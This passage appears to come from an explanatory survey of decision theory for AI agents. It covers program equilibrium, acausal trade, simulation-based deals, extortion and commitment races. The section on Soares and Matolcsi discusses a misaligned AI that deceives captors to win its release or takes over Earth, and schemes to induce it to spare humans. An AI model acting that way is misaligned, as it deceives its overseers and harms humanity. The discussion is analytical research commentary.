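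Nobody knows how large k has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem for mathematicians. The search could be hopelessly slow, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Critch, Dennis and Russell answer that the programs don't have to search in alphabetical order. If both happened to try the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish almost immediately.

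In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked the theory of limited searches in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. The work settles what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot can't be exploited, so it defects while CUPOD cooperates.

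Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome but doubted the argument, because swapping the two actions doesn't change the symbols inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues avoided this problem by designing a proof system in which the actions are interchangeable, so that swapping them in any proof gives another proof of the same length. Their theorem is about that system, and the argument might fail in a less symmetrical one.

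They also found a mistake in the earlier paper, which states that a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects" will cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the program proves the conditional, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the conditional is true. Proving the conditional therefore makes it true, and with a large enough k the program defects against everyone. FDT's logical counterfactuals are meant to prevent this kind of error. An agent that asks what would happen if it cooperated needs an answer that doesn't become true merely because it defects.

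It is still unknown whether two PrudentBots cooperate when each can search only for proofs of up to k characters. Each has to prove that another program's search with the same limit fails, and that proof might be longer than k characters. Whether it is depends on an open question in logic. The two PrudentBots cooperate if the proof fits within the limit and defect against each other if it doesn't.

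### Searching for both answers at once

FairBot defects only because it has failed to find a proof, which some people find unsatisfactory. In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026), transhumanist_atom_understander proposed a program that looks for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and acts on whichever it finds first. The program cooperated with the same opponents as FairBot, but it never found a proof that it should defect, so it ran forever against an opponent that always defects.

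A second attempt, in December, worked better. In *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), "I should cooperate" means that there is a proof that the other program cooperates, and "I should defect" means that a proof of the other program's defection comes before any proof of its own defection. This program cooperates with itself, again by Löb's theorem, and does defect against a program that always defects. If arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, its behaviour would depend on the order of the search, whereas FairBot would find a proof of anything and cooperate with everyone. The two conditions came from a brute-force search, and the paper gives no independent reason for them, so they don't yet amount to a theory of what a program should do.

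### Running the other program instead

Simulation also works with a small change. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every program in the chain has some chance of cooperating without running a simulation. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average. The last one cooperates and each of the others copies the one it simulates, so the two real programs always cooperate.

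The program can be exploited slightly, since it cooperates with a constant defector 10% of the time. But the defector scores only 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The programs play only once, but the levels of simulation serve as the earlier rounds. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, and neither can the simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem.

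Simulation is easier to use than proof when the other program is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything interesting about the network. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a simulating program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that neither person can gain by switching programs.

With three players, the chain of simulations becomes a tree. If each program simulates both of the others nine times out of ten, every simulation starts 1.8 more on average, and the process may never end. A program could simulate one opponent chosen at random, but if it saw that opponent defect, it wouldn't know whether the opponent was cheating or punishing the third player. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs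 the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations go. The paper also proves that without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that comparing code can.

### When simulation costs money

In practice, simulating someone takes time and computing power. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, imagine that Alice is thinking of letting an AI from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it isn't, Bobble takes her savings and all the profit, $150,000 in total. Alice can't trust Bobble, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither gains anything.

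Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to test the AI in a simulation and learn what it will do. If she always tested it, Bobble would always be honest and the test would be a waste of money, but if she never tested it, Bobble would cheat. In the equilibrium where they do business, she tests five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Cheating earns Bobble an average of 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000, the same as honesty. Alice expects to gain 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 by testing, and the same amount by trusting blindly.

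Lowering the price of a test doesn't make Alice test more often, because how often she tests depends on Bobble's incentive to cheat, which the price doesn't affect. If the price falls to $3,500, she still tests five times out of six, but Bobble cheats half as often. There is also still a bad equilibrium, in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without testing. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which the option to simulate leaves both players worse off, because they could cooperate only as long as one of them could keep her plans private.

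### Too many ways to agree

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any combination of average scores that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others can limit her to. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates 40% of the time, giving average scores of 1.2 and 4.2. The first player does badly, but better than if both defected, so this can be an equilibrium if each program responds to any departure by defecting.

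If one person submits a program that accepts only these terms and the other submits one that accepts only equal scores, both programs defect, even though each can read in the other's code why it won't cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot turn other games into such bargaining problems without solving them, and bargaining can fail badly when each side tries to commit first.

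Duclaux and colleagues examined which equilibrium a population of programs reaches. They started with eight programs, including FairBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect, and let those that scored well become more common. Universal defection was a possible equilibrium, but every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. This is encouraging, but the populations had time to adapt, which two programs that meet only once would not have. There is also no single best program to submit, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

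### An agent that can simulate its predictor

More computing power can also be a disadvantage. In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser is more powerful than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate her, but it understands in general terms how she makes decisions. She can run the predictor's whole program before she chooses, and so find out what is in the opaque box.

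Once she knows what the opaque box contains, taking both boxes gives her $1,000 more, so she takes both. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation because the reasoning is short. It leaves the opaque box empty, and her calculation correctly shows that it is empty. A less capable agent that couldn't run the predictor and took one box would have received the million.

The problem is awkward for UDT. A UDT agent sets aside what she has observed, but this one finds out about the box by calculating. If she can deduce the prediction from the predictor's code, she assigns it probability 1 whatever she supposes about her own choice, so her choice no longer seems to affect it. The prediction still depends on how she decides, because the predictor's program contains reasoning about her, but she can't make use of that dependence if she treats the prediction as settled.

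She would do better to decide, before running the predictor, to take one box whatever the calculation shows. The predictor could foresee that as well, and would fill the box. But this is the same problem as the digits of pi, since she has to settle on a policy before doing the calculation.

FairBot doesn't have this difficulty. A FairBot with an enormous limit on its proofs still cooperates with one whose limit is much smaller, as long as both limits are large enough. The stronger program can prove that the weaker one will cooperate, but its rule is to cooperate when it finds such a proof rather than look for the best reply. The weaker program can rely on that rule, so the stronger one's extra power does no harm.

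### Without the code

Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code notably artificial. Programs in the real world might have only partial information about each other, such as the results of a few tests or the name of the company that made the other program. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. They measure the information on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the exact program). In one series of experiments, programs cooperated only when at least 80% confident that they faced the kind of opponent they would cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at 0.47 on the scale, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it.

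They also prove, more generally, that no program can reward cooperation or punish defection if each player could make her program act differently without changing anything the other player's program can detect. In that case, if neither player randomises over programs, the only equilibria are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

Civilisations permanently out of contact are in this position, because nothing either does to its own programs changes what the other can observe. But the theorem assumes, as CDT would, that the other side's program stays the same when one player considers changing hers. Followers of EDT or FDT could reject that assumption if they had good reason to think the other side reasons as they do. FairBot gets its reason from the other program's code, whereas distant agents would have to infer from general principles what kinds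 of programs exist elsewhere.

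## Trade with a civilisation that can never be contacted

In acausal trade, each party does what the other wants because it has worked out that the other will do what it wants in return, although no message passes between them. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on agents who reason alike, but trading partners can differ in their reasoning and values as long as each can predict what the other will do. According to LessWrong's article *Acausal Trade*, a trader doesn't need direct evidence that its partner exists, and can work from an estimate of how likely that is.

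### How a trade would work

A civilisation looking for a partner must first work out who might exist. It can't observe the other region, so it has to rely on general knowledge, such as how often planets form and what evolution tends to produce. The LessWrong article suggests that a superintelligence would expect others to exist, because intelligence is useful for almost any goal.

Next, the agent has to work out what its partner wants and whether it can supply that. In the article's example, one program values time above everything and another values space. If the first program runs somewhere with plenty of space and little time, it can achieve little for itself but a lot for the second. The second may be running somewhere with plenty of time and little space. Both do better on average if each helps the other whenever its surroundings suit the other's goals better than its own. The partner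 must also be powerful enough to offer something worth having in return.

The two civilisations must then settle on the same terms, and each must carry out its half without ever learning whether the other did. A civilisation gains nothing by backing out if its partner predicted that it would, but one that is hard to predict can still cheat.

### An example with music and gardens

Suppose two civilisations each have 100 units of resources in their own region. One wants music and the other wants gardens, and both care about what exists in both regions. Each values its own good in a region at the square root of the resources spent on it there, so the first concerts in a silent region are worth much more to the music lovers than extra concerts at home.

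Alone, each civilisation spends everything on its own good and scores √100 = 10. If each gives half its resources to the other's good, each scores √50 + √50, or about 14.1. The music lovers' scores are:

| | Gardeners give half | Gardeners keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| Music lovers give half | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Music lovers keep everything | 17.1 | 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since keeping everything scores about 2.9 more in either column. Let p be the probability that the gardeners give if the music lovers give, and q the probability that they give if the music lovers keep everything. Giving is then worth 7.07 + 7.07p and keeping is worth 10 + 7.07q, so giving is better only if

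p − q > 2.93 / 7.07, or about 0.41.

If the gardeners are certain to give no matter what the music lovers do, p and q are both 1, and the music lovers should keep everything. They have no more reason to give to a completely generous partner than to a completely selfish one. They have reason to give only if their partner gives *because* it predicts that they will.

Smaller trades require less confidence. If each side gives one unit, giving lowers the music lovers' score by 10 − √99, or about 0.05, and receiving a unit from the gardeners raises it by 1. Giving is then worthwhile if it raises the chance that the gardeners give by more than about 0.05. But the gains are also small. If p is 0.1 and q is zero, the best equal exchange is about one unit each, which improves the music lovers' expected score by only half a per cent.

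### A contract that both sides can find

An even split is an obvious choice here because the two civilisations differ only in their tastes. If one had three times the resources of the other, they would face the same problem as agents practising ECL, who have to settle on one deal without negotiating.

*Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes acausal trade as a way to coordinate more widely, with each participant doing its part under a shared policy. Some contributors to LessWrong think of this policy as a *contract*, a small computation that each side lets control a limited part of its behaviour. The contract's output is the same whoever runs it, just as the Mayan and Chinese calculating machines give the same product. Laws and moral rules coordinate people in a similar way, because many people let the same rule govern a narrow part of what they do.

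Contracts would save a lot of computing, since neither side would have to model the whole of the other. But one sceptic asked how anyone could know that a huge, messy agent would follow the contract instead of ignoring it while others wasted resources on it. A defender replied that the contract should be based on reasoning about whole classes of agents, such as how many are likely to take part, rather than particular ones, but the sceptic was not persuaded. The two sides would also still have to settle on the same terms without communicating.

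### Armstrong's obstacles

In the series *Acausal trade* (2017), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong concluded that most of the difficulties were practical, though he had expected to find subtle theoretical problems. He imagines agents in separate rooms who will never interact and may not all exist. Suppose there are two rooms, and raising the other agent's utility by x lowers an agent's own by x²/2. If both agents certainly exist, each should raise the other's utility by 1. Each then loses ½ and receives 1, for a net gain of ½.

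Now suppose each agent thinks the other exists with probability q. It should stop giving once its loss from the next bit of help exceeds q times the other's benefit, which happens when x = q. It then loses q²/2 and expects to receive q², so its net gain is q²/2. If q is ½, the gain is only ⅛. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease", and it is the same pattern Treutlein found in ECL. Anything else that makes willing partners scarcer has the same effect. For example, agents may have incompatible ideas of fairness, or their designers may have built them not to trade.

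Unusual civilisations are especially badly placed to trade, because they can't tell anyone that they exist. Such a civilisation might treat its own existence as evidence that its kind is fairly common. But only agents of that kind have this evidence, so Armstrong expects them to trade mostly with each other. They probably also want similar things, so they have less to gain by trading.

Being unusual also makes it safer to cheat. Armstrong imagines that one human, who happens to make decisions in a way unconnected with everyone else's, gains control of all humanity's resources. Distant traders base their treatment of humanity on what they expect of typical humans, so this person can keep all the resources without being treated any worse. Humanity couldn't exploit this by planning to put such a person in charge, because the plan would make the outcome less surprising to the traders.

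In the discussion of *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni raises another reason why willing traders may be rare. CDT gives an agent no reason to commit to paying where the commitment can't affect anyone's prediction, as in Nesov's case. If agents who pay in such cases end up with fewer resources, competition will tend to favour agents who don't.

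Armstrong thinks there may be no acausal trade at all if agents are unusual enough and want different enough things. But there might be so many potential partners that a lot of trade happens anyway. He suspects that many are necessary, given how much guesswork is involved.

### Agents who might never exist

Some versions of acausal trade would include agents who don't exist but might have existed. Suppose Omega tells a woman there was an even chance that someone with completely different values would have been born in her place. If she reasons from a prior from before she knew her own values, as an extreme form of UDT might require, she would want whichever of them was born to give some weight to both sets of values. If every possible agent accepted this reasoning, they would all maximise the same joint utility function.

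Armstrong compares this to buying insurance against non-existence when it is too late. Before the coin lands in counterfactual mugging, an agent can profit from committing to pay, but no agent can commit to anything before it exists. Once it exists, it can only lose from the deal. A defender of UDT might answer that Nesov's woman has nothing to gain by paying Omega either. Armstrong accepts the comparison and thinks that someone who first hears of the game after losing the toss should refuse to pay.

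He allows some exceptions. An agent might suspect that it is a simulation run in advance to negotiate the deal, or a large network of other agents might enforce the deal. The people who might have been born instead could also exist in other worlds that the agent cares about, and helping them would then be ordinary acausal trade.

### Norms instead of bargains

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argues that people pay too much attention to bargains between pairs of civilisations. In the usual story, humanity simulates aliens who are simulating humanity, and so on, until they agree that humans will make some beautiful paperclips and the aliens will give some animals happy lives. Critch thinks that arguments would take much less computation than simulations, because an argument about mutual agreement can be finite, like the proof that two FairBots cooperate.

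Critch also thinks it is inefficient to produce goods for one partner at a time. A civilisation would do better to produce something that many others value, so that they all reward it at once. It could also help decide what the whole population of civilisations accepts, for example by refusing to take part in certain kinds of trade. He expects the results to look more like social norms than contracts.

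Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden or a national border. The norm is to get consent before crossing them. On a cosmic scale, civilisations would need some form of consent before filling another's region with copies of themselves. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been working towards such norms for a long time, by asking what beings who reflect on norms would agree to. He doesn't expect the norms to be so compelling that AI systems would automatically discover and obey them.

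A reviewer on LessWrong agreed that traders would mostly use abstract reasoning and that the whole "acausal economy" matters more than individual deals, but was less sure what the norms would be. The reviewer noted that human morality reflects conditions on Earth, and that most civilisations might, for example, hate logarithmic spirals for reasons unknown to us. Other civilisations might also consider humans too primitive to count, or treat humans as defectors because of how humans treat animals. The reviewer also doubted Critch's mathematical model, because searching for proofs is intractable.

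In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the people running a simulation we live in, or a god. One of his reasons is that a host could exist in so many ways.

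Bostrom argues that the host could influence regions even if it cannot physically reach them. It could model what the inhabitants do and let the results affect how it treats things they care about elsewhere. Inhabitants who worked this out would have a reason to consider the host's wishes. He thinks they could also have moral reasons to do so. Similarly, if everyone else in a shared sleeping compartment wants the window open, a traveller may have reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to insist on closing it.

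Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates and respects the host's norms. He suggests that the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. An AI's cooperativeness may in turn depend on its decision theory and on how easily its goals can be satisfied. Human goals seem fairly easy to satisfy, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

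*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens expand, and whether advanced minds come to think alike. Bostrom acknowledges that humans often don't know what cosmic norms require. This weakens the practical case considerably, because a host's existence gives us little guidance unless we can work out what it prefers. If its members disagree, there may also be no common norm to follow. Bostrom suggests that we could keep resources in reserve until a better-informed civilisation can decide how to use them, but notes that it might be unwilling to follow the norms.

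### Trade through simulations

A follower of CDT has no reason to trade with someone she can't affect, but she may have one if her partner predicts her decision by simulating it. Suppose the gardeners simulate the music lovers' decision and give half their resources only if the simulated music lovers give half of theirs. The music lovers can't tell whether they are real or simulated. If they are real, they lose 2.9 by giving. If they are simulated, giving uses up no real resources and causes the gardeners to produce music worth 7.1. Under CDT they should therefore give if their credence in being simulated is above about 0.29, and at even odds they gain about 2.1 on average. This assumes that the simulated music lovers care about music outside the simulation, as they would if they want music to exist everywhere.

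In May 2026, Tom Davidson argued in an online post, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, that such traders would want to simulate our world. His reasons were that humanity may soon be able to lock in deals, and that a simulation could show who gains power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. Davidson added that even people who simulated Earth for entertainment could sell this information to neighbours interested in trade. A commenter thought this argument was weak, because people often produce information that would be useful to others without selling it to them.

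Wei Dai replied that "we can't be very sure that acausal trade is even a thing", because nobody has a formal decision theory that implies it and has no serious apparent flaws. Even if acausal trade is possible, whoever is simulating us might follow a theory under which trading isn't rational. We might also have nothing they want, or the trade might take too many resources to arrange.

Davidson answered that people can know murder is wrong without having solved ethics. He added that CDT allows trade through simulations and that both EDT and UDT seem, at first pass, to support acausal trade. It would then be enough for some powerful agents to follow one of these theories. This agreement did not reassure Dai. Decision theorists worked for half a century before anyone thought to investigate updatelessness, so today's list of plausible theories is probably incomplete. He also wouldn't defer much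 to people who have thought about acausal trade for a long time, because people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas.

Both may be right. In a large enough universe, it wouldn't be surprising if some agents traded this way. But this tells us little about whether any agents simulating *us* are among them, and even less about whether we have anything to gain.

Dai also argued that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each would have to study a sample and base its generosity on the results. A civilisation could then benefit from others' generosity without being generous itself, and if enough did this, trade might collapse. Davidson replied that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each should also be simulated by about a million. Each could then reward the civilisations it simulates only if it sees them rewarding the ones *they* simulate.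 This would discourage free-riding without requiring any civilisation to simulate its own benefactors, although Davidson wasn't sure that civilisations could reach such an equilibrium. The checking would also take a lot of computation, because each simulation would have to show how the simulated civilisation treats the results of its own simulations.

### What humans have to offer

Even if acausal trade is common, humans may have too little to offer. Nate Soares argues this in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), against the hope that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would share the universe with us because its decision theory favours cooperation. In his example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips would cooperate with us only if that led to more paperclips.

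Suppose humans have such an AI locked in a box, and it could pay for its release by later giving them half the reachable universe. They study its code, decide there is a 50% chance that it would pay, and let it out. They would also have released a dishonest AI that looked the same to them, so p equals q, as in the earlier example. The AI gets out whether or not it would pay, so it has no reason to pay. To make a real trade, humans would have to understand the AI well enough for their decision to depend on what it would actually do. Soares thinks people who understood an AI that well could probably build one that was on their side in the first place.

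Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a trade that avoids this difficulty. If humans build a safe superintelligence and spread through space, they should simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI, and give ten real planets to any AI that takes over a simulated world but leaves its humans alive and free. An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing the humans, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. An AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible should spare them if its credence in being in such a simulation is above 1/11.

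That credence depends on how likely humans were to succeed. If the chance was 1%, an AI with thirder credences should spare the humans if successful humans run at least ten simulations and give it ten planets in each, or run one and give it a hundred. An updateless AI would reach the same answer by comparing 1% of the total planets it would receive with 99% of one planet. This supports Soares's comment that the number of simulations doesn't matter to the argument. Matolcsi would still run many of them, in case the first powerful AI reasons less carefully and responds only to a high probability of being simulated.

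Soares questions whether the successful humans would have enough to offer. A person may give humanity a 50% chance of success only because she doesn't know how hard the problem is. If it is very hard, humans will succeed in almost no branches of a many-worlds universe. If success required 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the survivors would be in about one branch in 4 × 10²², and Soares calculates that they would struggle to secure even one star for humans in the other branches. They would also have to divide what they offer among many possible AIs with different goals, such as making paperclips or giant gold obelisks.

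Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are anywhere near that bad. He also thinks the comparison should start from about 200 years ago, since humans in branches that split off then might also be willing to help. Soares replies that a wider group of rescuers also has many more failed branches to rescue. As for the variety of AIs, the humans in Matolcsi's proposal don't have to guess what an AI in another branch wants, because they can watch the simulated AI and then let it use the ten planets as it likes.

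The trade may also take very few resources. A reviewer of Soares's post accepts that decision theory won't get us a large share of the universe, but thinks a misaligned AI is fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. Soares's arguments are much more convincing against the hope of receiving half the universe than against the hope of keeping one planet. Even so, Matolcsi concedes that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who would rather fill ten planets with happy people than save one.

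In the discussion of the proposal, Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI that had taken over could run simulations of its own, so that young AIs would no longer expect to be in one run by humans. If humans rarely succeed, AIs would have far more resources to use for this. Matolcsi answered that running the simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs in them, and that some humans would give up much more than one planet to save Earth, whereas an AI that cares only about how many planets it gets would not. Such an AI should also ignore any simulation in which it has nothing to gain or lose by its choice.

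Dai doubts that humans can promise the payment. People today may want the deal because they fear for their families, but their descendants will already be safe and may see no reason to give up ten planets. Dai compares this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well honour the vow if it required only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai answers that future utilitarians could still regard that fraction as a serious loss, because each additional planet might be worth as much to them as the last.

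Matolcsi's scheme relies on rewards. An AI that harms the simulated humans gets no planets, but he would still let it run on a server. If the simulators instead threatened to make such an AI suffer, Soares expects that a well-designed agent would ignore the threat.

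## Threats made through prediction and the race to commit first

An agent that means to ignore threats must first recognise them. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, described a message that gets money out of its reader although the sender has no power to harm her. In the best-known version, called XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if she has termites or will pay, but not both. (Logicians call this condition "exclusive or", or XOR.) The homeowner has just received the letter, which explains all this.

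### Paying for good news

Under EDT she pays. If the predictor is infallible, paying means that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. She also pays if, for example, 1% of houses have termites and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given the letter, she has an even chance of termites if she refuses, so her expected loss is $500,000, compared with about $1,100 if she pays.

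Under CDT she refuses, because the termites are either there already or not, and paying makes her $1,000 poorer in both cases. She also refuses under FDT, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference by asking a refuser who has termites what would have happened if she had paid. A follower of CDT answers that the same letter would have come and she would have lost another $1,000, which implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. A follower of FDT answers that no letter would have come, because her decision procedure affects whether the predictor writes to her, though not whether she has termites.

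With an infallible predictor and termites in 1% of houses, the two policies compare as follows:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if a letter comes | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuses if a letter comes | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

Payers have termites as often as refusers do, but they get 99 times as many letters and pay each time. Yudkowsky, in *termite dilemma*, points out that the predictor could write to every follower of EDT in town whose house has no termites, while a refuser gets at most a free warning that she has them. He also objects to the word "blackmail", because the predictor didn't put the termites there.

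A defender of EDT can reply that among people who receive a letter, payers are far richer than refusers. They are richer only because the predictor writes to payers with sound houses and to refusers with infested ones. One-boxers make the same argument from wealth, but here it depends on leaving out everyone who got no letter.

The tickle defence also looks unpromising, though I think that depends on how the predictor works. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of EDT pays even if she knows herself perfectly, and even if she already knows that she will pay. But if the predictor reads only her settled disposition, and she knows what that disposition is, she can infer from the letter whether she has termites. Her act then adds no further evidence, so under EDT she keeps her money. Their objection works only if the predictor foresees the act itself, including any last-minute departure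 from her usual habits.

In a more promising reply, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* treats the case as an objection to updating on the letter, not to the evidential way of valuing acts. An evidentialist who chose her policy before any letter came would compare $10,990 with $10,000 and refuse to pay. But by the same reasoning she would have to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging after losing the coin toss, which many evidentialists won't want to do.

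Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR blackmail counts against EDT, but they offer a case without an exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice each time he sees red.

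John now sees red. If he doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he does pay, he might be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. In the version that Isaacs and Levinstein calculate fully, his credence falls to about 0.87. Under EDT he therefore pays if he dreads torture enough, even though half of payers and half of non-payers get tortured. The only difference is that payers see more red lights, just as payers get more letters in the termite case.

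Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a *ratifiability* requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict. Under this requirement, an act must still look best to someone who is sure she will choose it. They distrust such requirements because these sometimes forbid every option. Ahmed would reserve the charge of behaving like an ostrich for theories that recommend tampering with one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend that, but this reply addresses the ostrich label more than the case itself. John would again keep his dollar if he chose a policy before the coin toss.

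### Refusing to be extorted

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* gives an example of ordinary extortion, in which Omega knows an embarrassing secret and will publish it unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat costs Omega a little, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. Suppose publication would be as bad for the victim as losing $1,000. Once threatened, she should pay under both CDT and EDT, because paying is the smaller loss. Under FDT and UDT she should refuse, because Omega will rarely threaten someone who would refuse.

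Schwarz uses a similar story, in which Stormy considers blackmailing Donald, as an example of when it is better to be irrational. If Stormy knows that Donald would expose her whatever the consequences for himself, she won't blackmail him. Schwarz accepts that Donald benefits from this disposition, but denies that it makes refusal rational once a blackmailer has misjudged him and made the threat.

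Whether paying or refusing is the better policy depends on how accurately Omega predicts. If Omega forecasts both payers and refusers correctly with probability r, paying costs $100r on average and refusing costs $1,000(1 − r). Refusing is cheaper only if r is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If publication would be as bad as losing $1,000,000, r has to exceed about 0.9999. Refusing is therefore a poor policy against an extortionist who predicts unreliably and threatens severe harm, unless the target expects enough other threats for a reputation for refusing to matter.

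Suppose an extortionist demands $100. If the threat costs $1 to make and nothing to carry out, it is worth making at any chance of success above 1%, so the target's refusal has to be almost certain to deter it. If carrying out the threat costs the extortionist another $50, the chance of success has to be above 34%. Refusal is therefore most effective against threats that would hurt the extortionist as well as the target.

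Refusing to pay does not deter someone who would make the threat regardless. For example, a predictor might write to every homeowner once a year, having already put termites in the houses of those she predicts would not send her $1,000 on reading the letter. The predictor doesn't want the money and would continue even if nobody paid. A homeowner who follows CDT ignores the letter and gets termites every year. One who follows EDT pays. One who follows FDT also pays in this case, because her decision procedure affects whether she has termites.

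This suggests a more selective policy of paying only those who would make the threat anyway. But that policy gives extortionists a reason to become people who make threats regardless. A contributor to LessWrong suggested also refusing anyone who became like that only in order to get paid. To apply this exception, the target needs to know the extortionist's history as well as his present intentions, and distant civilisations would have to guess at both.

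It can also be unclear what counts as extortion. According to *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, people judge harm against a "default", what would happen if the other party did nothing. A baker who withholds bread from customers who don't pay isn't threatening them, because the default is that he keeps his bread. If two civilisations disagree about who owns a galaxy, one may offer to share it and the other may see that offer as a threat to seize half. A policy of refusing threats can't settle that disagreement, because each side would judge threats against its own default.

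Everyone in the debate agrees that the victim should commit to refusing beforehand if she can. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* treats her refusal under threat as loyalty to such a general commitment. The case is harder if someone threatens an AI the moment it is switched on, before it has committed to anything. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* gives three ways to justify refusing even then. The AI may care about other branches of reality where its refusal prevents the threat. It may think that refusing makes its present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or it may identify with an abstract computation that determines whether the threat occurs at all. Each is a claim about what exists, and someone who rejects all three has no obvious reason to refuse and let Omega publish the secret.

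### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko applied this kind of reasoning to threats from the future. He suggested that an otherwise benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not worked to create it, because people who expected the punishment would help build it sooner. Yudkowsky rejected the argument angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for five years. Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky worried that some variant of it might work. The ban made the idea famous, under the name "Roko's basilisk". Rob Bensinger wrote in 2015 that Roko had meant it as an argument against building such an AI.

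The argument fails at several points. Once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and can't change when it was built, so the AI has no causal reason to punish them. It would have an acausal reason only if people had acted differently *because* it would really punish them. To do that, they would have to predict its policy in detail, and Yudkowsky argued that humans don't know enough about a future AI. Their behaviour is the same whether or not the real AI would punish them, so it gains nothing from a policy of punishment.

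Even someone who could predict the AI would give it no motive to punish them if they ignored the threat. One can also just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for *helping* to build the first one, and nothing in the argument makes either AI more likely than the other. Critics of Pascal's wager raise the same objection about rival gods.

### Committing before looking

A victim can commit to refusing, but an extortionist can also commit to not backing down. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who look only at the consequences of their options and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will bully anyone who is likely to give in, and will yield to anyone who clearly won't back down. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the first to throw her steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve.

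Suppose that Ana and Ben have to divide $10. Each can commit to demanding $8 without finding out anything about the other, or can wait, see what the other has done and make the best of it. Ana's payoff comes first:

| | Ben waits | Ben commits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana waits | $5, $5 | $2, $8 |
| Ana commits | $8, $2 | $0, $0 |

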